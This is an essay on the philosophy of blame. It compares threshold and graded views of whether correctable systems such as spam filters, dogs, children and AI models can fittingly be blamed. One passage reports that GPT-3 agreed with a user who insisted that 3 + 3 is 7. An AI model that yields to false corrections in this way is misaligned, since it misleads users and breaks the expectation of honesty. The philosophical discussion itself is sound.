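# Threshold and graded views of which modifiable systems can fittingly be blamed

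## Why blame might reach every system that can be corrected

Blame is a response to someone's objectionable conduct, attitudes or character. Philosophers ask what sort of being can merit it, and the standard hard cases are young children, animals and people with severe mental disorders. Computer programs that adjust their behaviour in response to their errors are newer cases. They include junk mail filters, game-playing agents that learn from rewards, and language models that developers train on people's ratings of their answers. All of these are modifiable systems, meaning that feedback, training or redesign can change their later behaviour. One old defence of blame is that it improves later behaviour. On a simple reading of that defence, anything that can be corrected is a candidate for blame.

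Saying that something is "to blame" can mean little more than that it was the cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) gives the examples of a hurricane that is to blame for the destruction of a harbour and a cat that is to blame for knocking over a vase. In that sense, a spam filter is to blame for a lost wedding invitation. The disputed kind of blame is the kind a person gives up when forgiving someone, and philosophers disagree about what it consists of. Some take it to be a judgement, for instance that the other person showed ill will. Others take it to be an emotion such as resentment, a judgement joined to a desire that the person had acted differently, or any response that serves as a protest.

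*Instrumentalism about Moral Responsibility Revisited* (Jefferson, 2019) distinguishes three easily confused questions about this kind of blame: whether something can merit blame at all, whether it merits blame for a particular action, and whether blaming it would do any good. Jefferson uses "responsible agent" to mean the right kind of creature to be a fitting target of praise and blame. Whether that agent is blameworthy for a particular action is a further question. Someone can also be blameworthy even if reproach from a certain person would have no effect, because they do not respect that person as a moral authority. A fit target of blame, then, is a system of the kind that can merit blame, whether or not blaming it on a given occasion would be useful. An adult who keeps a promise is still a fit target, despite having done nothing blameworthy. If an adult breaks a promise and ignores every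 complaint, they are both a fit target and blameworthy, though blaming them may be useless.

### Reactive attitudes, excuses and exemptions

Much of the vocabulary comes from P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), which calls resentment, gratitude and similar attitudes "reactive attitudes" because they are reactions to the good will, ill will or indifference that people show towards one another. In Strawson's example, a helper who accidentally treads on someone's hand may cause as much pain as a person who does it in contempt, but the contemptuous act provokes a kind and degree of resentment that the accident does not. Indignation is resentment felt on behalf of somebody else. These attitudes rest on a demand that people show each other a reasonable degree of regard.

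Resentment can give way for two reasons, which the philosopher Gary Watson calls excuses and exemptions (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Moral Responsibility*). An excuse, such as "He was pushed", is a ground for not blaming an otherwise responsible agent for one act. Others may still demand regard from the man who fell on the hand, but he did not flout that demand. An exemption, such as "He's only a child", is a ground for not blaming an agent at all because of the kind of agent it is. The demand for regard then lapses, wholly or in part. Only an exemption therefore bears on whether an agent is a fit target of blame.

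People tend to take what Strawson called the objective attitude towards exempt agents, seeing them as something "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". One can talk to such a person, and even negotiate, but one can only pretend to quarrel or to reason. The word "trained" is suggestive for machines, because training is the ordinary way of dealing with a learning program, and Strawson groups it with the objective attitude, which he contrasts with resentment.

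### Smart's two boys and Strawson's complaint

A forward-looking justification defends blame by its good effects, above all on the later conduct or moral capacities of the one who receives it. In 1930 the philosopher Moritz Schlick put this bluntly, claiming that to ask who is responsible is to ask whom to punish or reward if punishment and reward are to have their intended effect. The best-known version is in J. J. C. Smart's 1961 paper "Free Will, Praise and Blame", which compares two schoolboys who neglect their homework. Tommy is so stupid that threats, promises and punishments make him no less likely to neglect it again, whereas the other boy is lazy and does respond to them. The lazy boy's environment may wholly determine whether he does his homework, but a threatening schoolmaster is part of that environment. Holding him responsible therefore has a practical point that holding Tommy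 responsible lacks. This is so even if determinism is true, meaning that the past and the laws of nature make every choice inevitable. Jefferson, who quotes the passage, concludes that for Smart, being a responsible agent requires only being open to influence by praise and blame.

Smart distinguished blame from dispraise, which is grading something low, as a shopper grades apples. A referee can dispraise a young philosopher's prose without blaming the philosopher for it. To blame someone is also to say that they are responsible, by which Smart meant only that they would have refrained if someone had given them a motive to. Sanctions supply such motives for the future.

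Smart held this view for decades. In *Ethics, Persuasion and Truth* (1984), he compared a man who hands a charity's money to an armed robber with a secret agent who gives away his colleagues' names at gunpoint. Each does what he most wants to do in the circumstances, so Smart considered them equally free. People hold only the secret agent responsible. Smart's explanation was that censuring him may encourage other agents to stand firm, whereas censuring someone for giving up a bag of money to save his life does no good. In the same chapter, he suggested that an inability to be influenced by threats or reasonable argument might be the test of diminished responsibility, and gave the kleptomaniac as an example. This view has considerable appeal because it gives a reason for exempting some agents and not others, and that reason does not depend on settling the free will debate.

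Strawson replied to accounts of this type the year after Smart's paper, citing P. H. Nowell-Smith rather than Smart as his opponent. His reply sets an "optimist", who bases blame on its efficacy in regulating behaviour, against a "pessimist", who thinks determinism would undermine blame. The pessimist objects that efficacy is not a sufficient basis for blame as people understand it, and adds that "it is not even the right sort of basis". Strawson rejected the pessimist's metaphysics but defended this objection. Resenting the man who trod on the hand is fitting because he did it with contempt. The resentment would also make him more careful, but that is a different kind of reason for it, and could apply equally to a man who had done nothing wrong. A theory stated only in terms of policy, treatment and control leaves out the attitudes that blame expresses, because those terms belong to the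 objective attitude.

Strawson granted at the end of the lecture that efficacy matters, and that people may have good reason to drop or modify a practice of condemnation once they find that it does not work. The effects of blame can therefore still settle whether blaming someone would do any good, but if he is right, they cannot by themselves make someone a fitting object of blame. Someone who accepts Strawson's complaint also still needs a replacement for Smart's test, because knowing that correctability is the wrong kind of ground for blame does not establish which capacities are the right kind.

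### The overextension argument

A second objection to basing blame on its effects is that too many things would then count as blameworthy. Campbell (1951), in *Is Free Will A Pseudo-Problem?*, raised it against Schlick ten years before Smart wrote. Suppose a dog steals the chops meant for its master's lunch, and the master can improve its motives the next time chops are within reach by punishing it. If being responsible just means having motives that punishment can improve, the dog is morally responsible, but nobody ordinarily thinks it is. Campbell's explanation was that people believe the dog, unlike a human being, could not help what it did because its action was causally determined. Readers can reject this explanation and still find the example a convincing objection.

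He also described a sincere but muddle-headed citizen who endangers the public by doing what he thinks is his duty, at great personal sacrifice. Others may reasonably pressure him to stop without thinking him wicked, and they may even admire him. It seems, then, that pressure can be effective whether its target is the wrong kind of thing to blame or is the right kind of thing but innocent.

The spam filter is a later and starker example than the dog. A typical filter scores each incoming message by how likely it is to be junk. When the user moves a message wrongly marked as junk back to the inbox, a filter that learns adjusts its scoring, and similar messages are more likely to get through. The overextension argument runs as follows.

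1. A system is a fit target of blame if blaming it tends to improve its later conduct.
2. Feedback tends to improve a spam filter's later conduct.
3. So a spam filter is a fit target of blame.

The argument is invalid as it stands, because premise 1 concerns blaming and premise 2 concerns feedback. It needs a further premise, that giving a system corrective feedback is a way of blaming it, and there is good reason to doubt this. Queloz (2020), in *The self-effacing functionality of blame*, points out that not every device for regulating offenders is a form of blame. Blame regulates conduct by making people more responsive to moral reasons. In his example, Tom responds to the torture of kittens with an irritated grunt. Enough grunts may teach the torturer to do it when Tom is not looking, but they don't convey why he should stop, so even the most primitive blame has to put the reason into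 some sort of words. Moving a message back to the inbox conveys even less than a grunt. It also corrects the filter equally well whether the user is cheerful or furious, while swearing at the screen without moving the message doesn't correct the filter at all.

An engineer can make a filter respond to rebukes, which creates a difficulty for a defender of a forward-looking account who says that filters receive feedback but never blame. Suppose a mail program has a complaints box, and its software treats each indignant complaint as a correction to the score of the message concerned. Rebuking the filter now improves it, so premise 1 applies without equating feedback with blame. Yet it is hard to believe that adding a complaints box makes the filter merit resentment. One might answer that words typed into the box are not really blame, since nothing at the other end can take up the reason they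 give. That may well be correct, but it places a condition on the recipient that premise 1 does not contain.

Smart's wording gives him a partial defence. He spoke of motives, and we need not suppose that a spam filter has any. But the dog has motives and responds to threats, so his account would exclude the filter and still include the dog. Later instrumentalists, including Jefferson, count improvement in moral agency, whereas Smart counted improvement in behaviour. Both responses require revising premise 1.

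### Threshold and graded views

On a threshold view, nothing below a minimum capacity is a fit target of blame to any degree. Defenders of this view add to premise 1 the requirement that the good effects of blaming a system can help make it a fit target only if it has the minimum capacity. On many proposals, this capacity is some ability to grasp moral reasons and act on them. If the filter lacks it, then however quickly the filter learns from its errors, it is exempt from blame, as an infant is, and improving it is only correction.

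On a graded view, fitness for blame itself rises continuously with the relevant capacities. Defenders of this view change a different part of premise 1, the assumption that a system either is or isn't a fit target. The conclusion then becomes a claim about how fit the filter is for blame. It may be fit only very slightly or not at all, depending on whether it has any of the relevant capacities.

Let *c* be the amount of the relevant capacity a system has, with zero for none, and let *F*(*c*) be its fitness for blame. (A single number is a simplification, since several capacities may matter and a system may be strong in one and weak in another.) On a threshold view, *F*(*c*) = 0 for every *c* below some minimum *m* greater than zero. On a graded view, *F*(0) = 0 and *F* rises continuously with every increase in *c*, so any capacity above zero makes a system fit for blame to some degree.

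The threshold definition leaves open how fitness varies above *m*, and most threshold views allow degrees there. Suppose *m* is 0.4 and three agents have capacities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. Defenders of both views can say that the third agent is a fitter target of blame than the second. They disagree about whether there is a minimum below which blame is never fitting, so the first agent has zero fitness on the threshold view and a small positive fitness on the graded one.

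People blame a ten-year-old less than an adult, but this doesn't favor either the threshold or the graded view, because both can explain it. Strawson's remarks on upbringing don't clearly support either view. He described young children as "potentially and increasingly capable" of being objects of the full range of moral attitudes, which suggests a graded view, but also as not yet truly capable of it, which suggests a threshold without a sharp boundary. He thought parents must strike a constantly shifting compromise between training a child and holding the child to account.

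Allowances for a bad start in life usually reduce how much blame a person merits for an act but leave the person a fit target of blame. They still count against using correctability to measure fitness. Campbell observed that people make such allowances although there is no reason to think that offenders with a harmful upbringing are any harder or easier to influence than others, so the degree of responsibility people assign does not follow the degree of correctability. A graded view that used correctability as its scale would have a worse problem, because it would make a filter that changes at a single click a fitter target of blame than a stubborn adult who has never taken a rebuke to heart.

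## Flexibility, norm representation and reason sensitivity

If being easy to correct does not make a system a fit target of blame, the main candidates for what does are flexibility, norm representation and reason sensitivity. Each can come in degrees, and a system can have a lot of one and hardly any of another.

### Flexibility

Flexibility is the range of behaviour and situations over which correction can change a system's conduct. It is distinct from how easily each change is made. Turning a thermostat from 18 degrees to 21 takes a second, but the thermostat is inflexible because the temperature is the only thing about its conduct that anyone can correct. A pianist with thirty years of bad fingering is flexible, even though her teacher may need months to change the way she plays a scale. The teacher can also correct her rhythm, posture and manners, and she can apply what she learns to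 pieces she has never seen.

A system's flexibility also depends on how long it has to change. A two-year-old could grow up to speak any language and follow almost any way of life, so over twenty years the child can change in more ways than an adult can. Over the next week, correction can alter only a few things the child does. Delon (2024), in *Letting Animals Off the Hook*, notes that the standards people apply to children take account of what they are starting to become. What children can become is a good reason to begin moral education early. But blame is a response to the agent who did the thing, so the shorter period is the relevant one for judging whether blame is fitting.

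Greater flexibility does not make conduct more moral. A swindler who changes his story each time a victim sees through it is highly flexible, and this flexibility makes him better at fraud.

### From conformity to commitment

A norm representation is an internal state that stands for what is required or forbidden and guides conduct. A system can relate to a rule, such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, in more or less demanding ways, and representing the rule falls between the least and most demanding.

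1. Conforming to the rule. A van too old to go faster than 50 never breaks the limit.
2. Encoding the rule as a statistical regularity. A driving program that has learned from recordings of the street predicts that cars travel at about 50, and matches them.
3. Representing the rule as a requirement. A learner driver knows that the limit is 50 even while every car around her is doing 60.
4. Being committed to the rule. A driver keeps to 50 when she is late, slows down when she notices that she has drifted above it, and accepts a speeding ticket as fair.

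If most drivers on the street did 60, the program would learn to do 60 too, whereas the learner would see that 60 was both usual and forbidden. She could also object to other people's speeding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* applies the term "normative cognition" to the mechanisms by which individuals learn, comply with and enforce norms. Enforcement is probably the best evidence of the three that someone represents a requirement, because an unusual speed gives the program a prediction error but no ground for complaint. (It is not proof: a speed camera enforces limits too.)

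A thermostat's setting is an internal state that guides what the device does, but it only determines when the switch closes and doesn't represent a requirement. If someone sets the dial to 5 degrees in January, the house will be kept at 5 degrees, and no state of the thermostat represents this as a mistake.

Dogs are harder to classify. Owners often take a guilty look as a sign that the dog knows it has broken a rule. According to studies cited in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* (Fleig-Goldstein, 2026), dogs give this look when they expect a scolding, even if they have done nothing wrong. The look is therefore evidence that the dog can predict its owner's behaviour, not that it represents its own act as forbidden.

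Some of the numbers inside a decision-making program seem to represent what matters and how much, which raises a similar question. In *Algorithmic fairness and resentment*, Babic and Johnson King (2023) argue that fairness depends on a decision-maker's relative concern for people from different groups, not on the outcomes for those groups. Their theory draws on Strawson's account of resentment. It holds that a decision-maker's preferences, including its attitudes to error, produce the thresholds at which it decides, so unequal concern for two groups shows up as different thresholds for them.

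A spam filter illustrates the link. Suppose that losing a genuine email is nine times as bad as letting a junk email through, and let *p* be the probability that a message is junk. The expected loss is 9(1 − *p*) from blocking the message and *p* from delivering it, so blocking is better only when *p* is above 0.9. A filter that blocks one group's messages whenever *p* is above 0.6 treats losing their genuine emails as only one and a half times as bad as delivering junk.

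A threshold of 0.6 does not show that the filter regards those emails as mattering less. Babic and Johnson King reason from concern to threshold, and inferring concern from a threshold is less secure. An engineer may have typed in 0.6, or skewed training data may have produced it, and the filter would run the same way whatever the number was. A number that functions as a valuation is not enough to show that the algorithm itself values something.

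### The strength of a commitment

A learner driver may know the speed limit and not care about it. According to the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami, whom Fleig-Goldstein quotes, someone who is committed to a norm, rather than merely aware of it, is prepared to criticise herself or accept criticism when she falls short, and to try to do better. Someone can therefore break a norm and still be committed to it. Fleig-Goldstein distinguishes four cases, based on whether someone is committed to a norm and whether she complies with it.

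| | Complies with the norm | Violates the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Committed to the norm | Praiseworthy moral agent | Accountable, and on the face of it blameworthy |
| Not committed to the norm | Mere conformance, not praiseworthy | Incompetent system, not accountable |

This grid groups a swindler who has never cared about honesty with a faulty machine. Fleig-Goldstein accepts something close to that result. He denies that anyone is both competent and irredeemably blameworthy, and holds that a person who persistently cannot adjust lacks a capacity. On his view, society may confine such a person because he is incompetent, not because he deserves it. But the swindler may be able to care about honesty and never have bothered to. Elsewhere in the paper, Fleig-Goldstein requires the capacity to have commitments. This is the better condition for being a fit target of blame, because a swindler who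 could care about honesty would still meet it.

Fleig-Goldstein proposes a behavioural test for whether a machine is committed to a goal, because he thinks reading beliefs off the inner workings of AI systems will remain infeasible for the foreseeable future. The test is for "meta-reflection", the capacity to keep doing as well as possible at a goal while the system's own limits change. The tester fixes a goal and a setting, changes one of the limits, and checks whether the system switches to the best strategy now open to it. For example, a chess program may have an excellent rule of thumb for looking five moves ahead. If an engineer then gives it the resources to look fifty moves ahead, it fails the test if it keeps the same rule when a better one is available. Fleig-Goldstein claims that meta-reflection towards a goal is necessary and sufficient for a commitment to that goal.

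He applies the test to two of OpenAI's older language models. GPT-3 would answer that 3 + 3 is 6, then apologise and agree if the user insisted on 7, whereas GPT-4 kept to 6. He counts GPT-4's persistence as a genuine but limited commitment to rational norms. The example is thin evidence, since GPT-4's training data may have included enough false corrections of simple sums for it to learn resistance as just another regularity.

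The same idea gives a way to compare how strongly systems are committed to a norm. Let *B*(*x*) be the set of pressures under which *x* fails to keep to the norm as well as it could. Then *x* is more strongly committed than *y* if *B*(*x*) is a proper subset of *B*(*y*), meaning that *y* fails under every pressure that makes *x* fail, and under at least one more. Suppose there are three vegans. The first eats meat when she is very hungry and there is nothing else, or to be polite. The second eats it only when starving on a desert island, and the third would die rather than eat it. Their sets are {hunger, politeness, starvation}, {starvation} and the empty set, so each is more strongly committed than the one before.

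Many pairs of agents have no ranking by commitment, because each gives in under circumstances where the other would not. For example, one vegan might give in only when a restaurant has nothing else, and another only to avoid social awkwardness. A graded view that used commitment as its scale would have to leave such pairs unranked or find a way to weigh hunger against embarrassment. Using a single number *c* for a system's capacity hides this difficulty.

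Giving in does not always show weak commitment, either. Two people may both eat meat on the island, one thinking it wrong and the other thinking the norm makes an exception for survival. Training in self-control might change what the first does, but it would not change what the second does, because she is already following the norm as she understands it.

The weakest part of the proposal is the claim that meta-reflection is sufficient for commitment. On this test, a stream that flows around a fallen log may count as having a weak commitment to reaching a basin. Fleig-Goldstein accepts this, and says the same of a toaster that orders its own bread, because he thinks nature has no sharp line here and that weak commitments do not make something a responsible agent. But nothing in a stream represents a requirement, and a stream cannot criticise itself or accept criticism, which was Bilgrami's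 condition. Persistence under pressure seems a good measure of a commitment's strength once there is other evidence that the system has one.

Fleig-Goldstein also holds that the right response to a failure depends on the limitations behind it. A driver who misses a new speed limit because another car is overtaking her dangerously has an excuse. If she misses it because work has overwhelmed her, she deserves the ticket but keeps her licence. If she misses it because she is drunk, and does so twice more, she loses her licence. He suggests that these cases differ mainly in whether the agent could improve. Limitations that nobody could reasonably overcome excuse her, those she could overcome leave her blameworthy, and those that prevent sufficient improvement undermine her competence. But being unable to improve then excuses an ordinary lapse of memory and disqualifies the habitual drunk driver,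 so the right response must also depend on how much failure the norm can tolerate.

### Reason sensitivity

A clerk who enforces a "no dogs" rule against a blind woman's guide dog represents the rule accurately and is committed to it, but he isn't sensitive to the reasons for making an exception. Huckleberry Finn, whom Delon discusses, by contrast helps his friend Jim escape from slavery while believing that he ought to respect the law and the owner's property. He represents a bad rule, but he responds to the fact that Jim is a friend and a person.

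Reason sensitivity is the capacity to recognise reasons and act on them. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza call the first part receptivity and the second reactivity, and use the distinction to set a minimum for responsibility. The two can vary separately. A teenager with good receptivity but poor reactivity may explain exactly why it is wrong to share a humiliating photograph of a classmate, and then share it because his friends are watching. A small child may act reliably on the few reasons she recognises, comforting every crying playmate but seeing nothing wrong in keeping a toy whose owner has gone home.

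Acting on a reason may also require a motive. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the philosopher Carissa Véliz argues that an agent needs relevant desires to act according to reason, and that algorithms have none of their own. If she is right, even a program that always identified the correct action would lack reactivity.

Sensitivity to reward or threat is different from sensitivity to moral reasons. Two drivers keep out of a parking bay for disabled people, one because somebody may need it and the other because of the fine. If the council abolishes the fine, only the second driver will start parking there. The fine gave him a self-interested reason to obey, and his obedience was no evidence that he could recognise a moral one. Fleig-Goldstein describes a similar pattern in dogs, which learn not to take food from the table but tend to take it once the punishment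 stops or the temptation grows. Smart's lazy schoolboy might be no different, since we know only that threats work on him.

The biologist Michael Levin's "axis of persuadability", which Fleig-Goldstein borrows, helps distinguish these. It arranges systems by the most efficient way to influence them. Changing a mechanical clock requires altering its hardware, while a pigeon learns from rewards and a person may respond to a good argument. Reasoning with a thermostat doesn't work, and rewiring a pigeon's neurons takes needless effort when it can be trained with seed. A system's place on the axis doesn't depend on how quickly it changes, since a pigeon may well learn from seed faster than a person accepts an argument.

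Whether an animal has any moral receptivity depends on how much it must understand to recognise a moral reason. On a busy road in Chile, a dog weaved through traffic and dragged an unconscious dog to safety. The philosopher Mark Rowlands, as Delon explains, thinks that such an animal can act for a moral reason because its emotion tracks something bad about the situation, even though it cannot judge that the situation is bad. Nomy Arpaly allows that a dog may act for reasons but denies that they can be moral ones, because a dog cannot grasp or track such things as respect for persons.

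Rowlands does not want to hold the dog responsible, but Delon argues that this is hard to avoid. On a prominent theory, people are responsible for actions that express good will, ill will or indifference, and good will is concern for the things that make an act right, whether or not the agent thinks of them as moral. If the dog's emotion is enough for a moral motive, it seems to be enough for good will. Rowlands must then accept that animals have some responsibility or mean less by "acting for moral reasons". Anyone who lowers the standard of receptivity to include a particular animal or machine faces the same choice.

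### Ranking five systems

The table ranks five systems on each capacity, with 1 as the highest, and includes a column for how easily someone can change a chosen behaviour in each system. The ranks are rough judgements about typical cases, measured against human norms.

| System | Flexibility | Norm representation | Reason sensitivity | Ease of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
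| Dog | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Two-year-old | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Adolescent | 1 | 1= | 2 | 4 |
| Adult | 2 | 1= | 1 | 5 |

The rankings for the three capacities differ at the top because the capacities mature at different times. Adolescents can do most of what adults can and have fewer settled habits, so correction can change more of their conduct. They understand that rules are requirements about as well as adults do. But adults rank higher on reason sensitivity, because acting on a reason when tired, angry or among friends takes self-control, which tends to develop later than understanding.

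The lower ranks are less secure than they look. The two-year-old ranks above the dog largely because she has begun to use words, which lets adults correct what she says and tell her that something is not allowed. Yet a well-trained dog may leave a sausage on the table for longer than she would, and would rank above her if the ranking depended only on strength of commitment to that rule. The ranking also depends on which norms are considered. Delon reports Dorna Behdadi's argument that dogs have their own practices, visible in play, in which they ask each other to acknowledge transgressions and do so themselves. A toddler would presumably do badly by those standards.

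Ease of change is inversely related to reason sensitivity. Jefferson argues that if responsibility were proportional to how easily someone can be influenced, children would be more responsible than adults. In her example, little Jane kicks little Jimmy, and an adult explains why it was wrong, asks Jane how she would feel, and perhaps withdraws her half hour of computer games. This may well influence Jane more than it would influence a grown-up, but she is less blameworthy than a grown-up who kicked Jimmy. When a one-year-old hits someone, Jefferson does not blame the child at all, but takes the hand away and says "no".

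The argument is more persuasive because Jefferson herself justifies blame by its effects. She replaces ease of influence with the capacity to be moved by moral reasons. The scale has to measure how well an agent can already recognise and act on moral reasons, not how much blame would improve the agent. If a defender of the older scale counted only influence that works through moral reasons, and ranked agents by how much they would gain from a rebuke, Jane might still rank above an adult because she has more to learn.

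## Threshold views: a minimum capacity for blame

If fitness for blame depends on how well an agent can recognise moral reasons and act on them, defenders of threshold views must say how much of that ability is enough. The main proposals set different minimums, so some agents meet one but not another.

### Moderate reasons-responsiveness

The best-known proposal comes from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They start from the mechanism behind an action, the process that actually produced it, such as ordinary deliberation. To test a mechanism, they keep its kind fixed and imagine it operating in other situations. *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility* (Coates and Swenson, 2012) quotes their full definition, on which a mechanism is moderately reasons-responsive if it meets two conditions.

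1. The agent would recognise reasons, some of them moral, in a pattern that makes sense to an outsider who understands the agent's values and beliefs.
2. There is at least one possible scenario in which the agent, given a good enough reason to act differently, would act on it.

The definition requires a pattern because a single correct recognition may be a fluke. In a case that Coates and Swenson adapt from the book, Eric counts a price of $1,000 as a reason not to buy a Super Bowl ticket. If he would not also count $1,001, $2,000 or $5,000 as a reason, he has not grasped why $1,000 was one. Similarly, a child who thinks it wrong to take Tom's sandwich, but sees nothing wrong with taking Tom's whole lunch, has not grasped why taking the sandwich is wrong. The pattern is judged by the agent's own values, so it can be unusual and still make sense. For example, a man who objects only to prices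 above $50,000 is understandable if he is rich enough.

The second condition is much easier to meet. Marcia has promised to collect a friend from the airport, but she is depressed, has trouble getting off the couch, and doesn't go. She admits that she had good reason to go and that she has been failing all her friends lately, so she recognises her reasons in a pattern. Coates and Swenson think she would have left the flat to win $1,000,000 or to escape a fire, even with depression affecting her deliberation, so she meets both conditions.

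Fischer and Ravizza set this bar low because they think that a mechanism able to react to one sufficient reason is able to react to any. This is hard to accept, because escaping a fire does not show that Marcia could have got up for a friend. In 2005 the philosopher Michael McKenna proposed requiring a reaction in more than one scenario, though not in as wide a pattern as receptivity requires. He called this "weaker reactivity", a confusing name for a stricter condition. The scenarios presumably need to be of different kinds, because otherwise a fire in the kitchen and a fire in the hall would be enough. Marcia would still meet the condition, since both money and fire would move her, but someone whom only a fire could move would not.

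Fischer and Ravizza also require agents to take responsibility for their mechanisms. Mele (2025) explains in *Moral Responsibility: Agents' Histories and Little Agents* that agents do this by seeing themselves as people whose choices affect the world and as apt targets of the reactive attitudes, and by basing both beliefs on evidence. Infants fail this requirement, but so do some adults. Mele describes Phil, a kind man who has long believed, for philosophical reasons, that nobody is an apt target of these attitudes. If Phil cheated a neighbour, the neighbour's resentment would presumably be as fitting as it would be toward anyone else who did the same.

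The words "some of them moral" exclude most animals. A dog may react to many reasons, but it fails the test unless an emotional response, such as the Chilean rescue dog's, counts as recognising a moral reason.

### A fair opportunity to avoid wrongdoing

Brink and Nelkin (2013), in *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility*, think that acting on a sufficient reason in only one scenario is too little for blame. They distinguish strong responsiveness, which is recognising and acting on sufficient reasons every time, from weak responsiveness, which is doing so at least once. Requiring strong responsiveness would excuse every weak-willed adult, because such people fail to act on a reason they recognise. Requiring only weak responsiveness would allow blame for people who respond in just one extreme circumstance. They choose a standard in between, requiring that the agent regularly recognise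 sufficient reasons and act on them. They deliberately leave "regularly" vague, and reject Fischer and Ravizza's idea that acting on reasons needs a lower standard than recognising them.

Brink and Nelkin also suggest judging a person's capacity by how she acts in similar situations. To judge whether fear prevented a woman from doing her duty, for example, it may be best to consider only situations in which she faces fears of a similar kind or size. By that standard, Marcia's response to a $1,000,000 prize is little evidence of whether she could have kept an ordinary promise. Brink and Nelkin list clinical depression that causes listlessness among the obstacles to acting on one's own judgement, along with paralysing fear and damage to the prefrontal cortex. If Marcia's depression is severe enough, she could fall below their minimum while still meeting Fischer and Ravizza's.

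Threshold views judge people by the capacities they have, whether or not they use them. Someone who could have resisted a temptation but didn't has no excuse, so it is important to know who could have resisted. Hieronymi (2007) begins *Rational Capacity as a Condition on Blame* with Gary Watson's puzzle about how to distinguish recklessness, weakness of will and compulsion. A weak-willed drinker and a compulsive one may both take the drink while judging that they should not, and a minimum for reactivity to reasons is of little use unless we can tell them apart.

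Brink and Nelkin call these capacities normative competence, and argue that competence and situational control together give an agent a fair opportunity to avoid wrongdoing. A bank clerk who opens the safe at gunpoint is competent but lacks situational control. He has an excuse for this act but is still the kind of agent who can fittingly be blamed, so only competence is needed to be a fit target of blame. Animals and small children fall short of this minimum. They act intentionally, either on their strongest desire or by working out how to get what they already want, but they can't step back from a desire and evaluate it as competent agents can.

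Competence is also partly emotional, because a person without empathy may find it hard to see that an injury is wrong. Brink and Nelkin suspect that severe psychopathy impairs responsiveness to reasons without eliminating it. They allow that some psychopaths may be legally but not morally responsible, since it may be possible to recognise what is illegal without recognising what is immoral.

### Capacities that depend on circumstances

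The views so far set the minimum as an amount of capacity that an agent has in all circumstances. The philosopher Manuel Vargas denies that there is such an amount. As Holroyd sets out in *Two Ways of Socializing Moral Responsibility*, Vargas holds that the ability to respond to moral reasons depends on the circumstances as well as the agent, and that it is a collection of abilities. Seeing that someone is upset, recognising a right and arguing that one has a duty may each draw on a different mixture of perception, emotion and reasoning.

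Vargas's example is stereotype threat, where stress from an activated stereotype impairs a person's performance. Psychologists disagree about how large this effect is, but a night without sleep would also serve as an example. Vargas says that the person is not a responsible agent in that setting, whereas others would say that they are a responsible agent with an excuse. In the notation used earlier, *c* belongs to an agent in a situation, so the same person can be above the minimum at home and below it in an examination hall.

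Vargas chooses the minimum by its effects, favouring the standard that would best help people in the actual world recognise moral considerations and respond to them. A standard that required sensitivity in nearly every situation would leave almost nobody responsible, and people would lose the benefits of holding each other to account. This justification is forward-looking, but it avoids Smart's test because it applies only to the general standard. Whether a particular person is responsible then depends on that standard, even if blaming that person would do no good.

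Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit share the aim of fostering sensitivity to moral reasons, but their view allows blame for some people whom Vargas might exclude. They count people as responsive to reasons they cannot yet see if the expectations of an audience could make them sensitive to those reasons. A man who sees nothing demeaning in his joke may still be a fit target if the thought of his colleagues' objections could bring him to see that it is demeaning. Holroyd, who defends a version of this view, points out that it does not specify the audience fully. The audience might include only people the man is likely to meet, or anyone in the moral community whom he could imagine meeting. On the second reading, even a man surrounded by people who laugh at the joke would count as able to learn better.

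### The Kantian view

On a Kantian view, accountability is all or nothing, because a being either can take itself to be answerable to moral demands or cannot. Blameworthiness for a particular act still has degrees. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant held that the degree depends on the obstacles the agent had to overcome, so someone who lies calmly for a small profit merits more blame than someone who lies in terror.

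Fischer and Ravizza similarly treat responsibility as a threshold and blameworthiness as a matter of degree. But they base the threshold on responsiveness to reasons, which an agent can have more or less of, whereas Kant's accountability does not come in degrees.

In Kant's own version, free choice lies outside the natural world of causes, to which fear and illness belong, so it is hard to see how these obstacles could hinder a free choice more in one case than in another. Philosophers can keep the two levels without this metaphysics, but they then need to explain why accountability arrives all at once when the psychological abilities behind it develop over years.

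### Exemption and mitigation

One argument for having a minimum at all starts from the difference between exempting someone and merely blaming them less.

1. An exemption withdraws the demand that an agent show regard for others. Mitigation leaves the demand in place and reduces the blame for failing to meet it.
2. A demand either applies to an agent or does not.
3. Some agents have so little capacity that the demand does not apply to them.
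4. So there is a minimum capacity below which no blame is fitting.

Brink and Nelkin dispute the sharp contrast in premise 1. They regard exemptions as excuses that cover many actions and last a long time, and note that criminal law treats insanity as an excuse. Excuses vary in how many actions they cover, how long they last, and whether the obstacle lies in the agent or the situation. Childhood affects many actions for a long time and is a fact about the agent, whereas failing to notice someone's foot is brief, affects few actions, and is due to the situation. These cases look like different kinds because they differ in all three ways. But a phobia can last for life and affect few choices, and dementia brought on by dehydration can affect every choice for a short time.

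A defender of the argument could accept this and rely on premise 2. But people make many demands of each other, and these begin to apply at different times. Parents may reasonably expect a five-year-old not to bite but not yet expect her to keep a secret. Strawson himself allowed that the demand for regard can lapse in part. If each demand has its own minimum, a child passes these minimums one by one, and her overall fitness for blame rises in small steps.

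Premise 3 is also weaker than it seems. The easiest examples are newborns, who have no ability to recognise moral reasons, but a graded view also gives them zero fitness for blame. Supporting a minimum above zero requires an example of an agent who has some of the ability and still merits no blame. A two-year-old who comforts a crying playmate is a plausible example. If she then bites him, a defender of a threshold view will say that she merits no blame, and a defender of a graded view will say that she merits almost none. Ordinary reactions to toddlers are not precise enough to show which is right.

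### Unfair sanctions

Brink and Nelkin's account suggests an argument from fairness.

1. To blame someone is to impose a sanction, if only reproach.
2. It is unfair to sanction someone who had no fair opportunity to avoid doing wrong.
3. An agent who could not have understood a demand had no fair opportunity to meet it.
4. So it is unfair to blame such an agent.

The argument is convincing about punishment. Nobody should jail a man with advanced dementia for walking off in another patient's coat. It is less convincing about private blame, because a woman who resents her brother for years without showing it has not obviously imposed anything on him. Brink and Nelkin (2024) have since argued that people can blame without emotional engagement, and blame that is neither felt nor expressed is even harder to regard as a sanction.

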